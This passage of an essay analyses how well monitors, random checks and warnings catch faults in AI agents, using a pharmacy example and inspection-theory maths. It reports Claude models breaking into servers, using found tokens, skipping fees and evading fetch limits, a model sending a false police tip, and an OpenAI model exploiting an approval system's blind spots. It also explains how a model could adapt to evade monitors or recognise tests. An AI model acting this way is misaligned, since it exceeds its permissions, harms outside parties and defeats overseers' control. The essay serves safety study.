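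Anthropic's search order helps explain the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. The company later added tests that allowed access, but still looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins before milder ones. The police tip came from a test that allowed access and was relatively mild, so it fell outside the early search on both counts.

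The first break-ins acted as a category warning for the investigators. They reasonably looked for more break-ins first, since those were the most serious known problem, but this delayed their search for other kinds of fault. Giving a code reviewer a list of known bugs carries the same risk.

Most of the other cases involved a model that ran into an obstacle:

- Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool that it needed, so it exploited a flaw on a university's server and ran commands there.
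- Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens for a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it.
- While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.
- In other runs, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal real-world impact. It describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence would make a good category warning for anyone supervising an agent, since it would point them to runs in which something failed. But it wouldn't have led anyone to the false tip. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content there, and Claude faced no obstacle.

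As Rijo points out, the October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can estimate how common such actions are or how precise its flags were. The review was still under way, with a larger pool of lower-risk transcripts left to scan.

Anthropic has since built tooling that blocked all of the described cases in the company's tests. That is a sensible minimum, but the people who built the tooling presumably knew those cases, so the result is weak evidence that it would block unfamiliar ones. A false-alarm rate would also help in judging the tooling. Anthropic seems to want more evidence too, since it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

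### A system that adapts to its monitor

The searches missed things because of where people and software looked, and none of these failures required a model to hide anything. According to Anthropic, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four break-ins.

The arithmetic so far also depends on faults appearing independently of the monitor. Drug interactions don't become subtler when a hospital buys new software, but an AI system's faults might become subtler when it is monitored. A capable model could work out which actions lead to a block and choose others. Training could have a similar effect even if the model doesn't intend it. If developers penalise only the faults that a monitor flags, training will tend to remove the faults the monitor can recognise and preserve those it can't. A hit rate measured before this happens will then overstate the share of faults the monitor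 catches afterwards.

OpenAI has reported that a long-running model learned an approval system's blind spots and used them to get around it. The company says it then paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt the monitoring to examine whole sequences of actions.

One response is to have a *trusted monitor* check the work of a stronger model that developers trust less. Developers are confident that the monitor won't deliberately help another model hide misconduct, often because it is too weak to plan this. The approach is studied in AI control, the design of safeguards meant to work even against an uncooperative model. Experiments have generally found that a trusted monitor and a limited amount of human review make serious harm less likely but don't eliminate it.

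"Trusted" refers to a monitor's likely motives, not its ability. A weak model may miss a subtle fault because it doesn't understand the work, while a stronger model that does may be harder to trust. Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's own transcripts, which probably helped interpret complicated runs but carried the usual risk that the reviewer shares the blind spots of the model it reviews. Even a monitor that does well against deliberate attacks misses some, as Apollo Research found with auto mode's classifier.

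Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that some oversight methods rely on properties of current models that may not last. Readable written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitoring uses, is plausibly one of these properties.

### Random checks of unflagged work

*Inspection theory* is a branch of game theory that grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. It asks how an inspector who can make only a few checks should use them against someone who would prefer to avoid detection. Suppose a violation brings a gain *G* if nobody notices and a loss *L* if the inspector finds it, and the inspector checks with probability *q*. The violation doesn't pay if

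$$qL > (1-q)G, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If people read only flagged items, *q* is zero for everything the monitor misses, so no penalty, however large, makes a difference. Reviewers can measure the monitor's precision from the flags they read but not its hit rate, so they never learn that it has a blind spot.

The pharmacy's better monitor flags 208 of the day's 10,000 answers. If the staff could make 250 checks instead of 200, they would have 42 left for the 9,792 unflagged answers after reading every flagged one. If they chose these at random, a bad answer that wasn't flagged would have a 0.43% chance of being checked. By the formula, that would deter a violation only if the loss from being caught were more than 232 times the gain from getting away with it. It isn't clear that an AI system would respond to such a threat at all, so the checks are more useful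 for finding faults than for deterring them.

They are much better at finding a fault that recurs. If 100 of the unflagged answers contain the same fault, the chance that the 42 checks catch at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{100}{9792}\right)^{42} \approx 35\%$$

If the fault appears 100 times every day, the chance of catching it within a week is about 95%. If it appears once a day for 100 days, the chance over the whole period is again about 35%. Catching one instance may also lead to the others, because staff who know what the fault looks like can search all the answers for it. Anthropic widened its search in this way after it found the fourth break-in.

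An agent can do serious harm in a single act, such as deleting a company's live database, and a 0.43% chance that someone reads about it later offers little protection. Limiting what the agent can access would protect the company more.

The checks can also put an upper limit on how many bad answers the monitor misses. In a 30-day month, the staff make 1,260 random checks. Suppose they recognise every bad answer they open and find none. The highest rate *p* consistent with this at 95% confidence satisfies

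$$(1-p)^{1260} = 0.05$$

which gives a *p* of about 0.24%. A clean month therefore still allows for about 23 bad answers a day among the unflagged ones. The monitor in this example misses two a day. To show that the number is no higher than that, the staff would need nearly a year of checks without a single find, and with two misses a day they would probably find one before then. If they recognise only half of the bad answers they open, the limit from a clean month doubles to about 0.48%.

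The limit also applies only to the average over that month, so the checks could easily miss a fault that appeared in a burst on one afternoon. An update to the model could make the month's checks irrelevant.

Category warnings can make the spare checks more productive. Most of the pharmacy's bad answers concern children's doses, and if the monitor's misses follow the same pattern, about 1.6 of the two daily misses are among the 484 unflagged answers on that subject. Using all 42 checks there would find a miss about once a week, compared with once in 117 days if the staff spread the checks over all subjects. But nobody would then check unflagged answers on other subjects. If the system adapts, some checks have to remain random across all the answers, even though they will usually find nothing.

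### How well warnings last

The general warning "this assistant can make mistakes" is hard for a model to evade because it doesn't depend on recognising any particular mistake, so there is no detection threshold to stay below. But it is hard to evade because it gives reviewers so little information.

More specific warnings are easier to get around, because reviewers who concentrate on the categories in a system card pay less attention to faults elsewhere. The warnings also come largely from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Anthropic withheld the full results of tests for extreme misconduct, such as blackmail, from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's output had often identified the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. A model that adapts could therefore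 undermine both the warnings and the flags, since developers base both on behaviour they have observed.

Haiku 4.5 is also the model that sent the false tip, nine months after that card came out. Better results on blackmail would hardly have drawn anyone's attention to a police form. A warning about what the system could do, such as "this agent can submit forms on real websites", might have been more useful. It would have been true whatever the model's tendencies, and it suggests an obvious precaution. Such warnings are probably the most reliable kind for a system that adapts, because nobody has to predict how it will behave.

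Any specific warning can become outdated, though. A new version may fix an old weakness and introduce another, and the same version may behave differently once it has new tools. Sometimes a warning was wrong from the start. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report that corrected the previous one, which had rated a risk as very low. The later report also described how a few contractors had used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. They could do so for several weeks, until an outside tip alerted Anthropic. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but during those weeks it would not have known that any assurance about access to its models was out of date.

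Random checks are a poor way to tell whether a warning is out of date. Only about 62 of the pharmacy's 1,260 monthly checks would be of answers about children's doses. If all 62 answers were good, up to 4.7% of the unflagged answers about children's doses could still be bad, at 95% confidence. The actual share in the example is 0.33%, so a month with no bad answers found would be no reason to withdraw the warning. Repeating the original tests after each change to the model or its tools would give a clearer answer, as long as the model doesn't recognise them as tests.
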